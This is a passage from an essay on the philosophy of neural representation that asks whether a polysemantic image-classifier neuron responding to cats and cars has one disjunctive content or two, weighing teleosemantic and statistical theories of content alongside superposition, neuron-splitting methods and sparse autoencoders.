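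The published evidence about unit 55 doesn't include any of these tests. Shi and colleagues point out that a description in words may fit a feature very well even if the network doesn't use that feature, and that strong claims about a feature require an intervention and a measurement of its effects. One weak reason to think the car response is useful is that many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step, so connections that served only a useless response would tend to fade.

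### A content for each readout

The philosopher Ruth Millikan distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer, which is the part of a system, or the other creature, that takes the representation as input and acts on it. *Teleosemantics* explains the distinction with monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm and look down when they hear a snake alarm. A call is true when the listeners' response to it would help them survive. So the leopard call is about leopards because of what the listeners do, even if the caller sometimes makes it for other reasons.

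The consumer can also be inside the same animal. A frog's visual system produces a certain state whenever something small, dark and moving passes, and the frog's prey-catching system responds by shooting out the tongue. On Millikan's account, the state means that there is food where the frog snaps, because there had to be food there on the past occasions when the response served its function of feeding the frog. There only had to be food often enough for the response to be worth keeping, whereas Dretske's strict definition of indication would require the state to be a reliable sign of food.

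All three readouts take N as input, so N has three consumers. To find out when N's firing helps each of them, we can set N to zero and see what changes. Each entry gives the readout before and after.

| Readout | Picture of a cat | Picture of a car |
|---|---|---|
| cat = ReLU(N − M) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| dog = ReLU(M − N) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| car = ReLU(N + M − 1) | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

N's firing helps the cat readout only when there is a cat, and it helps the car and dog readouts only when there is a car. It helps the dog readout by cancelling M. On Millikan's account, N's firing therefore seems to mean "cat" for the cat readout and "car" for the other two. The ambiguity answer needed a fact about the network that determines which content a firing has, and this might be it.

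However, N sends the same activation to all three readouts. When there is a car, N's firing means "car" for the car readout, which is true, but "cat" for the cat readout, which is false. A factory whistle can similarly signal one shift to stop work and another to start, but neither shift receives a false message. The false message to the cat readout does no harm, because M also fires and the two cancel out.

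We might try to avoid this result by including M's silence in the conditions for success, since N's firing leads to a correct "cat" only when M is silent. Millikan excludes some conditions from content because they don't vary along with the state. A frog needs oxygen and gravity to catch its dinner, but its state doesn't mean "food in the presence of oxygen and gravity". M's silence can't be excluded on that basis, since M is silent for only some of N's firings. If we include it, N's firing means "a cat and no dog or car" for the cat readout. This resembles an old objection to Millikan, that the frog's state would have to mean "food that isn't infected, with no crow standing nearby". Alternatively, N has a content for the cat readout only together with M.

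It also isn't clear that N has three consumers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan sometimes treats the producer and consumer of an inner representation as different subsystems and sometimes as the same system at different times. If the consumer is the whole network a moment later, its job is to give the right label, and N's firing helps it do that whenever there is a cat or a car. In that case, N has the single content "cat or car".

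I think there is some reason to count the readouts separately. An error in the cat readout changes its own weights but not the car readout's, so each has its own history of correction. But the two are this easy to separate only because each readout detects one thing. Unit 55's activation also goes to many neurons in the next layer, which don't have labels, and some of them may be polysemantic too. If each consumer gives the unit a content, the unit could have many contents, including some as hard to determine as the one we started with.

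### What the producer responds to and what the network is for

The philosopher Karen Neander thinks that what a state represents depends on the system that produces it, at least in perception. On her view, a state means "red" if the visual system has the function of producing it in response to red things. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how this differs from Millikan's account. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see red things, such as the rising sun, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Evolution favoured the state because it kept the kimu away from snorf, so for Millikan it means something like "no snorf here". For Neander, it means "red", because red things cause it and the absence of snorf does not. Pietroski points out that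 the kimu would run towards a red flag amid a crowd of snorf.

N's producer is the set of connections leading into it, and training strengthened its responses to both cats and cars. So both meet Neander's main condition. She adds another condition for cases in which a system responds to one thing by responding to another, as the eye responds to a dog by responding to the light from it. In that example, the condition makes the dog the content. But N doesn't respond to cats by responding to cars, or the other way round, so this condition rules out neither.

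Neander's account can therefore give N two functions more easily than Dretske's can. A tongue is for eating and for speaking, and it isn't failing at one when it does the other. Similarly, N could have the functions of responding to cats and of responding to cars. On Dretske's account, if N had the function of indicating cats, it would be supposed not to fire when there was no cat, so it couldn't also have the function of indicating cars. But having both response functions doesn't settle whether N has two contents or one disjunctive content.

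Her account would probably make those contents more about appearance than about animals and vehicles. Neander argues that the frog's state means "small, dark and moving", because a frog's visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that a system doesn't have. InceptionV1 can't detect whether a cat is alive or a car has an engine, so unit 55 would be about features like whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork.

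Shea's 2018 account starts from the task functions of the whole system. These are, roughly, the outcomes that the system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. A state's content comes from the relation between the state and the world, such as a correlation, that the system uses to perform those functions and that helps explain how it succeeds.

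The two-neuron network's task function is to label pictures correctly, and feedback during training stabilised that function. N's firing makes a cat more likely, makes a car more likely and guarantees a cat or a car. Any of these correlations could be useful, but the simplest explanation of how the network succeeds is that N fires for a cat or a car, M fires for a dog or a car, and the readouts compare the two. If N's firing meant only "cat", that would not explain why the car readout adds N to M. So I think Shea's account favours the disjunctive answer, while Millikan's favours a separate content for each readout if we count the readouts as separate consumers.

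### The same neuron with a different job

Landau and Keren argue that correlations alone can't determine what a machine-learning model's states represent. They criticize the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models get larger, their representations become more alike because they all come closer to the structure of a single reality. To test this, researchers give two models the same inputs, measure how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, and check whether the two sets of similarities match.

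According to Landau and Keren, a match between two models shows that they organise their inputs in similar ways, but not what either represents. If both models have a state that occurs for dogs and occasionally for foxes, comparing the models does not show whether the state means "dog". Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more chances for accidental matches and that many reported similarities disappeared when they corrected for this. Landau and Keren think that determining a state's content requires looking at what it does for the system and how later parts use it.

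Suppose we keep N and its weights the same but connect it to a different later layer. The new layer has one readout, equal to N, which is trained to detect whether something is blocking a driveway where only cats and cars ever turn up. N still fires for the same pictures, so comparing activations would show no difference. But silencing N now makes the only readout fail for both cats and cars. On Millikan's account, N's firing means something like "the driveway is blocked", a single content that doesn't mention cats or cars.

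This supports Landau and Keren if a state's consumers help determine its content, but Neander would deny that they do. In both networks, training strengthened N's response to cats and to cars, so a theory based only on the producer gives N the same content in both. Landau and Keren suggest functional theories as a promising approach, but they don't test one on an actual neuron. They also suggest that interpretability research, which traces how the parts of a network interact, could identify the consumers. Researchers would need to identify unit 55's consumers before they could apply Millikan's account to it.

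### Are functions definite enough?

Fodor's main objection to teleological theories was that functions are no more definite than causes. If all the small, dark, moving things around a frog are flies, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things are equally useful to it. We can say that the function of the frog's visual system is to detect either, but if the content of its state depends on which description we choose, we haven't explained the content. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies teleosemantic ideas to AI systems, discusses this complaint. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says the complaint was a leading source of the idea that the whole project might be doomed.

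The usual reply is that selection favours a trait because of only some of its effects. Hearts always pump and thump together, but the thumping didn't help anything survive. This distinguishes useful effects from by-products, but it doesn't settle which of two useful effects matters. The frog got food by responding to small, dark, moving things, so the fly's look and its nutritional value both help explain why selection favoured the frog's state.

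Image classifiers have a version of this problem because of their labels. Training compares the network's output with a label, so it strengthens responses to whatever people labelled "cat". If they had consistently labelled red pandas "cat", training would have strengthened N's response to red pandas as well. So we could say that the cat readout's function is to detect cats or to detect things that people labelled "cat". The cat in the photograph caused the person to choose the label, and the label caused the update, so both helped to shape the weights. Neander's reply works fairly well here. The network receives the photograph but not the label, so it can be sensitive only to how the things with that label look, not to the label itself.

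It's harder to choose between "cat or car" and two separate contents. The total change to each of N's weights is the same whether we add up the changes from cat pictures and car pictures separately or together, so it gives no reason to say that training favoured one disjunctive response over two separate ones. The changes from cat pictures came from the cat readout, and those from car pictures came from the dog and car readouts. This is some evidence that N has two functions, but that inference again assumes that we should count the readouts separately.

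Some philosophers have tried to make functions more definite. Nicholas Agar suggested that the frog's state means "small, dark, moving food", which combines the properties that explain why selection favoured that state. This works for the frog because the things that fed it had all those properties. The same method would give N the content "a cat and a car", but almost none of the pictures that shaped N showed both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Price argues that every trait has a single correct function and offers principles for finding it, while Millikan's critics think that appealing to consumers only moves the problem. For example, we could also describe the function of the frog's motor system as turning towards food or as turning towards small, dark, moving things.

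David Papineau and Daniel Dennett think we may not need to solve this problem for simple systems. Papineau holds that content is indefinite in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. InceptionV1 lacks these, so on his view there may be no fact about whether N means "cat or car" or has two contents. This is easier to accept for N than for a person. Someone who meant "cat or car" by a word would answer questions differently from someone who used the word in two senses, one for cats and one for cars, but we can't question N.

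## Can response statistics single out one content?

Neuroscientists often decide what a cell represents by finding the stimulus that makes it respond most. Several philosophers have built theories of content on the same idea, in which a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical connection with, regardless of its function. These theories allow for misrepresentation, because a fox can trigger a state that has a stronger connection with dogs.

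Suppose we show 1,000 photographs to a neuron like unit 55. The numbers are invented, and no photograph shows both a cat and a car.

| Photographs of | Number | Neuron fires for |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 100 | 90 |
| cars | 100 | 80 |
| neither | 800 | 8 |

The neuron fires 178 times in all. We can ask how often it fires when a cat is present, or how often a cat is present when it fires.

| Candidate | Chance of firing, given the thing | Chance of the thing, given firing |
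|---|---|---|
| cat | 90/100 = 0.90 | 90/178 = 0.51 |
| car | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/178 = 0.45 |
| cat or car | 170/200 = 0.85 | 170/178 = 0.96 |

"Cat" comes first in the column for firing rate, and "cat or car" comes first in the column for the chance of the thing given firing. This ranking doesn't depend much on the numbers. The firing rate for "cat or car" is an average of the rates for cats and for cars, so it can't be higher than both. Adding a disjunct can't lower the chance of the thing given firing.

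The philosopher Hartry Field called the first kind of connection world-to-head and the second head-to-world. Dretske's requirement that a state make its object certain is an extreme version of the head-to-world connection.

### Rupert's best test theory

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, relies on a version of the first connection. He holds that an inner symbol refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. He measures efficiency with a success rate:

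success rate = (times Ks caused this symbol) / (times Ks caused any symbol at all)

Horses might cause only 5% of a person's "horse" thoughts, because most come from conversation or from other thoughts. But when a horse does cause a thought, the thought is nearly always "horse", so the success rate of horses could be 99%. A cow on a dark night may also cause a "horse" thought, but cows usually cause "cow" thoughts, so their success rate for "horse" is low. The most efficient cause may also be less common than another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a kind that triggers a symbol on all three encounters is a more efficient cause than one that triggers it on four out of six.

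We can apply this to our neuron by treating the other neurons in its layer as the other symbols and assuming that every photograph activates at least one of them. The success rates are then 0.90 for cats and 0.80 for cars, so the neuron refers to cats.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that which direction matters more depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An animal that loses little by attacking the wrong thing needs a "prey" state that rarely misses prey, even if it gives many false alarms. If attacking the wrong thing is deadly, the animal needs a state that occurs only when prey is there. Rupert replied that people often don't respond in the best way, and that a human thought doesn't automatically produce a particular action. Those replies don't apply to an image classifier, because training pushes its responses towards fewer errors and a neuron's activation always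 feeds into the same sums. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the direction that matters for unit 55 may depend on how heavily training penalised misses and false alarms.

### Only natural kinds

Rupert counts only natural kinds as candidate contents, meaning kinds that sciences other than psychology find useful. The objects that have ever broken a windscreen don't form a natural kind, because no science has a use for that group. This rule excludes "horse, or cow on a dark night", and it also excludes cars, because people make them.

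What our neuron refers to therefore depends on the rule. If the neuron fired for all 100 cars and, as before, for 90 cats, cars would have the higher success rate, but under Rupert's theory it would still refer to cats.

Rupert has two main reasons for the rule. A naturalistic theory should relate inner symbols to the kinds that the natural sciences supply, and psychologists explain more when they assume that natural kind terms refer to uniform kinds. But both reasons concern natural kind terms, which he treats as a separate class for simplicity, without claiming that every inner symbol is one. We would have to know that the neuron is a natural kind term before applying the theory to it, and that is a large part of what we are trying to find out.

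Suppose we let cars compete anyway. Rupert allows a symbol to refer to two kinds, as "jade" does, if their success rates are roughly equal, no other kind does substantially better, and the kinds below them do much worse. It is unclear whether 0.90 and 0.80 are roughly equal. He suggests using statistical significance to decide whether one rate is really higher than another. With 100 photographs of each kind, this difference is close to the usual 5% cut-off. With 1,000 of each and the same rates, the difference would be far beyond the cut-off. The neuron could start out referring to both cats and cars and end up referring only to cats, just because it had received more photographs.

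Even if the neuron refers to both cats and cars, it could have one content or two. Rupert's theory is about extension, the group of things a symbol applies to, and that group is the same whether the neuron means "cat or car" or has "cat" and "car" as separate contents. He derives a content from an extension by finding the natural kind to which all and only its members belong, and there is no such kind for cats and cars.

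### Usher's measure

Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information, a quantity from information theory. This sounds like the chance of the thing given firing, which would favour "cat or car". But Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, explains that to compare several objects for one state, we should take the probability of the state given each object. As Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, set out the measure, it amounts to

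log₂ [P(firing, given the thing) / P(firing)]

The neuron's overall chance of firing is 0.178 whichever candidate we consider, so they rank in the same order as they do by firing rate. "Cat" scores 2.34 bits, "cat or car" 2.26 and "car" 2.17.

Usher has a good reason for choosing this direction. A vulnerable animal gives many false alarms, so its "danger" state may occur mostly when there is no danger. If a state meant whatever is usually present when it occurs, this one would not mean "danger".

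Usher's second condition for the content "cat" is that a cat must be more likely given this neuron's firing than given any other neuron's. For our neuron that probability is 0.51. If another neuron fires for 70 of the cats and for nothing else, its probability is 1, and our neuron fails the condition. Our neuron also fails the first condition for "car" and for "cat or car", because it has a higher firing rate for cats than for either. On Usher's theory it would have none of the three contents.

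Artiga and Sebastián object that theories of this kind don't allow a state to have a disjunctive content. Usher's first condition rules out such contents because it requires the firing rate for a state's content to be higher than for any rival, and the rate for a disjunction can equal but not exceed the highest rate among its members.

### Mutual information and Eliasmith's account

Usher's formula covers only cases where the thing is present and the neuron fires. Standard mutual information averages over all four combinations of the thing being present or absent and the neuron firing or not firing. It measures how much learning about one reduces our uncertainty about the other.

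*Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* explains uncertainty in terms of yes-or-no questions. It takes three questions to find out which of eight equally likely states a system is in, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Before we know what is in a photograph, the uncertainty about whether the neuron fires is H(0.178), or 0.676 bits. If there is a cat or a car, the neuron fires 85% of the time, which leaves 0.610 bits. Otherwise it fires 1% of the time, which leaves 0.081 bits. The first case covers a fifth of the photographs, so the average uncertainty left is

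0.2 × 0.610 + 0.8 × 0.081 = 0.187

The mutual information between the neuron's firing and "cat or car" is therefore 0.676 − 0.187, or about 0.49 bits. The same calculation gives 0.21 bits for "cat" and 0.16 for "car". Usher's version of mutual information and the standard version give different answers for the same neuron.

*How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith, 2000), a doctoral dissertation, ties the content of a neural response to the set of causally related events that has the highest statistical dependence with that response "under all stimulus conditions". Eliasmith thinks both directions of this dependence matter. An observer asks how likely the response is given the stimulus, but the animal has only its own neural responses and needs to know how likely the stimulus is given the response. Standard mutual information would be a natural measure of this dependence, since it covers all conditions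 and is the same in both directions. If we use it, the neuron's content depends on the set of all cats and cars.

However, Eliasmith (2005) holds that content depends on both statistics and the neural decoders, which define how later stages transform a representation. In the two-neuron network, each readout combines N and M differently, so appealing to decoders would bring back the question of which readouts count.

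### Wider and narrower candidates

If any set of things can be a candidate for the content, "cat or car" need not have the highest standard mutual information. Suppose the eight other photographs that triggered the neuron came from ten showing red pandas. "Cat, car or red panda" then scores about 0.55 bits. The set of the 178 photographs that made the neuron fire scores 0.68 bits, the maximum, because knowing whether a photograph is in that set removes all uncertainty about whether the neuron fired. If that set were the content, the original disjunction problem would return.

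The other two measures have similar problems. The chance of the thing given firing reaches 1 for "anything at all", and the firing rate can be higher for a narrower set. Suppose 60 of the cats face the camera and all of them trigger the neuron, while only 30 of the 40 seen from behind do. The firing rate is then 1 for "cat facing the camera" and 0.9 for "cat". Rupert considers a version of this problem in which stereotypical tigers trigger "tiger" more reliably than other tigers. He replies that stereotypical tigers aren't a natural kind and that, even if they were, their success rate would probably be close enough to that of tigers in general for the symbol to refer to all tigers. The first reply again relies on the restriction to natural kinds.

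Usher mentions a different restriction when he compares a kind with "any other kind known by the network". The obvious list of kinds known by the two-neuron network is its three labels, cat, car and dog, which would exclude "cat or car". But that list would also exclude whiskers and wheels, and neurons between the input and the labels often seem to detect such features. Saying that a network knows a kind also seems to assume that some of its states already have contents.

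We could instead drop the competition between candidate contents. *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* (Sober, Shapiro and Roche 2018) considers the view that a belief has a proposition as its content precisely when the two are positively correlated, and points out that this allows misrepresentation. But our neuron is positively correlated with all three candidates. Its firing raises the chance of a cat from 0.10 to 0.51, of a car from 0.10 to 0.45, and of one or the other from 0.20 to 0.96. To choose between contents, the paper uses natural selection as well as correlation, identifying circumstances in which selection favours a belief with content X over one with content "X or Y".

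### More cars or a higher threshold

The next table shows how the figures change when we vary the photographs or the cut-off for counting a response as firing. Each cell gives the figures for "cat", "car" and "cat or car", in that order.

| Case | Chance of firing, given the thing | Chance of the thing, given firing | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original photographs | 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.51, 0.45, 0.96 | 0.21, 0.16, 0.49 |
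| 200 cars and 700 others | 0.90, 0.80, 0.83 | 0.35, 0.62, 0.97 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.57 |
| 500 cats, 500 cars, no others | 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.53, 0.47, 1.00 | 0.01, 0.01, 0 |
| original photographs, higher cut-off | 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.46, 0.54, 1.00 | 0.11, 0.15, 0.37 |

In the first three rows, the neuron responds to each kind of thing at the same rate. Doubling the number of cars makes "car" score higher than "cat" on the second and third measures. When every photograph shows a cat or a car, the mutual information for "cat or car" drops to zero, since we already know that one of them is there.

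It's hard to believe that the neuron's content changes in these cases, because nothing about the neuron has changed. Artiga and Sebastián make a similar objection using droneflies, harmless insects that look like bees. If a predator's warning state responds equally to both, and droneflies are more common, most warnings will be false alarms. They say that if content depended on how common things are, killing some bees could change what a frog's state means. This is a good objection to ranking candidates by the second or third measure, but it is weaker against Usher's first condition and Rupert's success rate, because killing bees doesn't change how often the remaining bees trigger the state.

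But firing rates also depend on the sample. If every cat in our photographs were facing away, the neuron's rate for cats would be 0.75, and "car" would have the highest rate, at 0.80. Usher suggests assuming a neutral context, in which the circumstances that favour one option balance those that favour another. For photographs, it isn't clear what mixture of front and back views would be neutral.

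We have to choose a mixture because information in this sense is defined by a probability distribution over events (Isaac 2018). The training photographs seem the least arbitrary choice, but using them would make content depend on a network's history. Usher's theory would then lose what he counts as an advantage, that Swampman, who has no history, can mean what we mean as long as he can categorise things as we do.

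With the higher cut-off in the last row, "car" beats "cat" on all three measures, because fewer cats than cars produced a strong response. Whether this matters depends on whether the cut-off is the neuron's own threshold. Raising that threshold changes the activations that later layers receive, so a change of content is plausible. Usher discusses neurons in monkeys that responded to cats and then, after the task changed, to animals with long legs. He thinks their content changed with their responses, which seems reasonable.

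A researcher can raise the cut-off for firing from an activation of 1 to 2 without changing anything in the network. We could calculate mutual information without a cut-off by using the activations themselves. But Rupert's success rate depends on whether a symbol occurred, so we can't apply his theory to unit 55 until we decide how active it has to be to count as firing.

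## Is a single neuron the wrong thing to ask about?

Every theory so far has looked for the content of one neuron's firing, and perhaps that is the mistake. If neurons are like the letters in a word, unit 55 never had a content of its own, and we don't have to choose between the single content "cat or car" and two separate contents.

The two-neuron network seems to support this reply. A cat produces activations of (1, 0) in N and M, a car produces (1, 1) and a dog produces (0, 1), so each pair seems to represent a single kind of thing.

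However, a cat with a dog gives the same pattern as a car, and a red panda gives (0.6, 0), a fainter version of the cat's pattern. Using patterns instead of single neurons separates cats from cars, but it introduces a rarer mix-up between cars and cat-dog pairs and still doesn't separate red pandas from cats. We need some geometry to see whether a better vehicle could avoid these errors.

### Two features or three

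On a graph with N on the horizontal axis and M on the vertical axis, each feature is an arrow from the origin. Cat points right to (1, 0), dog points up to (0, 1), and car points diagonally to (1, 1). Researchers call this arrow the feature's direction.

In the earlier example, one neuron's activation is cat + car and the other's is cat − car. There are only two arrows, (1, 1) for cat and (1, −1) for car, and they are at right angles, so if we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each axis lines up with one feature. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* illustrates this as one way for neurons to become polysemantic. In this case, treating the turned axes as the vehicles, instead of the neurons, removes the puzzle.

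Turning the axes doesn't help with three features. A flat graph has room for only two directions at right angles, so the third arrow has to overlap with at least one of the others. The two equations N = c + k and M = d + k have three unknowns. If we add 1 to cat and to dog and take 1 from car, N and M stay the same, which is why a cat with a dog looks like a car.

This is the geometry of superposition. The idea was not new, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave what they believed was the first clear demonstration of it in a neural network. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer neurons and then rebuild the list. One network had two neurons and five features of varying importance. When every feature was present all the time, the network gave the two most important features directions at right angles and dropped the other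 three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Storing another feature is useful but causes interference. When two arrows overlap, the presence of one feature looks like a partial presence of the other. If the arrows point in opposite directions, the false signal is negative, and a ReLU at the output turns it into zero. The features then interfere only when both are present. Without the ReLU, storing more features than neurons is never worthwhile. In layers with many neurons, the overlaps can also be very small, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

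*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, also from 2022, measures how much of a dimension each feature gets. The overlap of two arrows is the sum of the products of their coordinates. A feature's capacity is its squared overlap with itself, divided by the total of its squared overlaps with every feature, including itself:

- cat: 1² / (1² + 1² + 0²) = 1/2
- dog: 1² / (0² + 1² + 1²) = 1/2
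- car: 2² / (1² + 2² + 1²) = 2/3

The capacities add up to 5/3, out of a maximum of 2 for two neurons. Three arrows 120 degrees apart would reach that maximum, but they would need negative activations, which N and M can't have. In the paper's own model, training gave each of the most important features its own dimension, made moderately important features share dimensions, and ignored the least important.

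These are small networks trained on invented data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large language models.

### What counts as a feature?

All of this assumes that cat, car and dog are the features. If we count c + k and d + k as the features instead, the same network stores one feature in each of its two neurons, at right angles and with no interference. Elhage and colleagues accept the general point that whether a network represents features as directions depends on what we take the features to be.

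*Toy Models of Superposition* also says that cat and car are features whereas cat + car seems to be a mixture, but the definitions of a feature it considers show how hard that distinction is to justify. If any function of the input counts as a feature, cat + car does too. If a feature has to be something people understand, "cat or car" qualifies, and the restriction might exclude real features that nobody understands yet. The paper prefers to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though it acknowledges that this is slightly circular and doesn't insist on it.

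That definition might exclude "cat or car" for an ordinary image classifier, but the network trained to detect a blocked driveway might well have a neuron for it. So the geometry can't show that N's real contents are "cat" and "car", because there is no superposition in the network until we have chosen those as the features.

### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

We could divide the neuron and ask what each part represents. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assumed that a neuron responds to unrelated things because a separate chain of earlier neurons for each thing leads to it. They studied the second-to-last layer of three ResNet image classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and calculated how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to its activation by each photograph. An algorithm then sorted these lists of contributions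 into two groups, each treated as a "virtual neuron". They assign a new photograph to the group whose average list is more similar to its own.

The method splits N cleanly into a cat part and a car part, because a cat's contributions are (1, 0) and a car's are (0, 1).

For real neurons, Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to measure how similar the photographs in each group were. Their groups were more distinct than those from O'Mahony's method, which compares whole layers of activations. A whole layer also responds to things unrelated to the neuron, such as a boat in the background, while the contributions cover only what fed that neuron. But Dreyer and colleagues fixed the number of groups in advance, so the algorithm will split the photographs even for a neuron that responds to only one thing. The results followed the same trend with three, four or five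 groups, which doesn't show how many contents a neuron has.

These virtual neurons exist only in the analysis, whereas *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) builds the parts into the network itself. It also starts from the strongest activations and the contributions from the layer below, but its algorithm determines the number of groups automatically and leaves out unclear cases. Each group becomes a new subunit. If a connection matters clearly more to one group, that group's subunit gets its whole weight, and if several groups share it, their subunits divide the weight equally. For N, the cat subunit gets the weight on c and the car subunit gets the weight on k. A shiny-surface input that mattered equally to both would give half its weight to each. Because the subunits' weights always add up to the original weights, their outputs add up to the original output, and the rest of the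 network behaves exactly as before.

Bağcı and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, an image model. They scored how similar the images that activate each unit are. The original neurons scored 36.2, the subunits 64.9, and the best rival method 56.9. The model's accuracy at labelling images stayed at 84.3%, while some rival methods lost up to seven points. On another score, which checks whether a one-concept description predicts a unit's activation, the subunits led by only 34.1 to 33.0, and their score varied between runs by nearly as much as that gap.

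Splitting N by its wiring gives Fodor the reason he needed to treat its firings as two symbols, so that N can mean both "cat" and "car". The cat part has a single root, because cars no longer activate it. Splitting also suits Neander's view that content depends on what produces a state, since each part has its own inputs. It doesn't help Millikan much, because the network adds the parts together before any later layer receives them, so no consumer can respond to one part without the other.

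The red panda is still a problem. Its contributions to N are (0.6, 0), which become identical to a cat's because DUNE rescales every list to the same length. The cat part is therefore equally a "cat or red panda" part. One layer further back, at the eyes and the furry face, the contributions are (0.4, 0.6) for a cat and (0, 0.6) for a red panda. Depending on how strictly the algorithm groups these lists, it would either give red pandas their own part, which would be right every time, or leave them with the cats. Either way, we don't get a part that means "cat" and that red pandas set off by mistake.

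### Combining neurons into directions

The other approach leaves the neurons whole and looks for directions that run across them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run many inputs through the larger network and record the activations of one layer each time.
2. An encoder turns each record into a longer list of feature strengths, none of them below zero.
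3. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, to rebuild the original activations.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the rebuilding error plus a penalty for using features.

The penalty makes the list sparse, meaning that only a few features are active at once. Without it, the autoencoder could copy each neuron into a feature of its own and leave the rest of the list empty, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* explains. Some versions keep only a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty.

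Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the image classifier that contains unit 55. She trained autoencoders with two to eight times as many features as neurons on five early layers, which don't include unit 55. In one of these layers, earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves at some angles but not others. The autoencoder found features for several of the missing angles. It also split some polysemantic neurons into separate features. One neuron that detected boundaries with fur on one side became a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature.

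Her most relevant case is a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder mostly split it into one feature for each curve, as we'd hope, but it also produced a third feature for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault. She trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties, and as the penalty increased, the double-curve feature got weaker and the two single-curve features got stronger.

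The penalty is a likely reason. In Gorton's version, it multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its arrow and sums the results, which gives the total length of the arrows that the decoder adds up. Suppose each curve activates the shared neuron and one other neuron, each by 1. An autoencoder could represent a curve with one arrow for each neuron, with a total length of 2, or with a single diagonal arrow of length √2, about 1.41. A larger penalty favours the single arrow, and then no feature stands for "either curve".

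The same could happen with unit 55. One penalty setting might give features for "cat or car", "cat" and "car", and another only "cat" and "car". The disjunctive content would then appear or disappear when a researcher changed the penalty, even though the image classifier stayed the same. Gorton called her paper a very early report and gave examples rather than a systematic test, so we don't know how often features change like this.

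### How many features should there be?

Researchers also choose how many features the autoencoder has. This choice matters in the two-neuron network because each row of the table uses a larger set of features than the row above, yet every set rebuilds every pattern perfectly.

| Features available | Car, (1, 1) | Cat with a car, (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| cat (1, 0) and dog (0, 1) | cat + dog, length 2 | cat at strength 2 + dog, length 3 |
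| the same, plus car (1, 1) | car, length 1.41 | cat + car, length 2.41 |
| the same, plus (2, 1) and (1, 2) | car, length 1.41 | one feature, length 2.24 |

With two features, the autoencoder can represent a car only as a cat with a dog. With three, it recovers the contents we started with. With five, "a cat with a car" has its own feature, and neither "cat" nor "car" is active for that picture. The pressure toward features for combinations is general, because one straight arrow to a pattern is always shorter than a route with a bend in it.

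Feature splitting happens when a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones, such as cats facing the camera and cats facing away. Absorption happens when a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. Suppose one feature is "animal" and another is whatever distinguishes cats from other animals. A single arrow that combines the two is shorter than their combined length, so the autoencoder may use it for every cat. The "animal" feature then fires for dogs and birds but not for cats, and "animal, except for cats" is hardly better as a content than "cat or car".

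Barez and colleagues list splitting, absorption, duplicate features and instability between training runs among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. A study of grammatical number gives examples of narrow features. In a small language model, one feature that could have been mistaken for "plural noun" seemed to pick out plural nouns for people, such as "children". The study also mentions a very large autoencoder, with 34 million features, trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of its features was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

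Repeating the training can give different features too. Bağcı and colleagues ran several methods three times on the same data and measured how similar the resulting directions were. The highest-scoring sparse autoencoder, a type designed for stability, scored 86.85%, and DUNE scored 91.66%. The comparison slightly favors DUNE, because the autoencoders started from different random weights each time and DUNE doesn't use random starting weights. Principal component analysis, a much older way of finding directions, scored 100%. But its directions scored 33.0 on the measure of how alike each unit's images are, worse than the original neurons. So a method can find the same directions every time without those directions having clear contents.

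A realist about content needs the right penalty and the right number of features, and nothing in the network determines either. Choosing the settings whose features make the most sense doesn't solve this, because a unit scores higher for making sense if it responds to images that look alike or fit one description. A unit for "cat or car" scores badly by design. This may be a good way to find useful features, but it builds in the restriction to natural properties that some philosophers had to argue for. A low score therefore can't be evidence against a disjunctive content, and the disjunction problem arises again in the choice of features.

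Directions may also be the wrong vehicle. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* questions the assumption that a feature is a single direction. In the two-neuron network, a car half hidden behind a tree might give k = 0.5 and the pattern (0.5, 0.5). This pattern lies in the same direction as an ordinary car's, but the car readout, ReLU(N + M − 1), gives 0. Whether that readout is positive depends on which region of the graph the pattern falls in.

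### One car and many neurons

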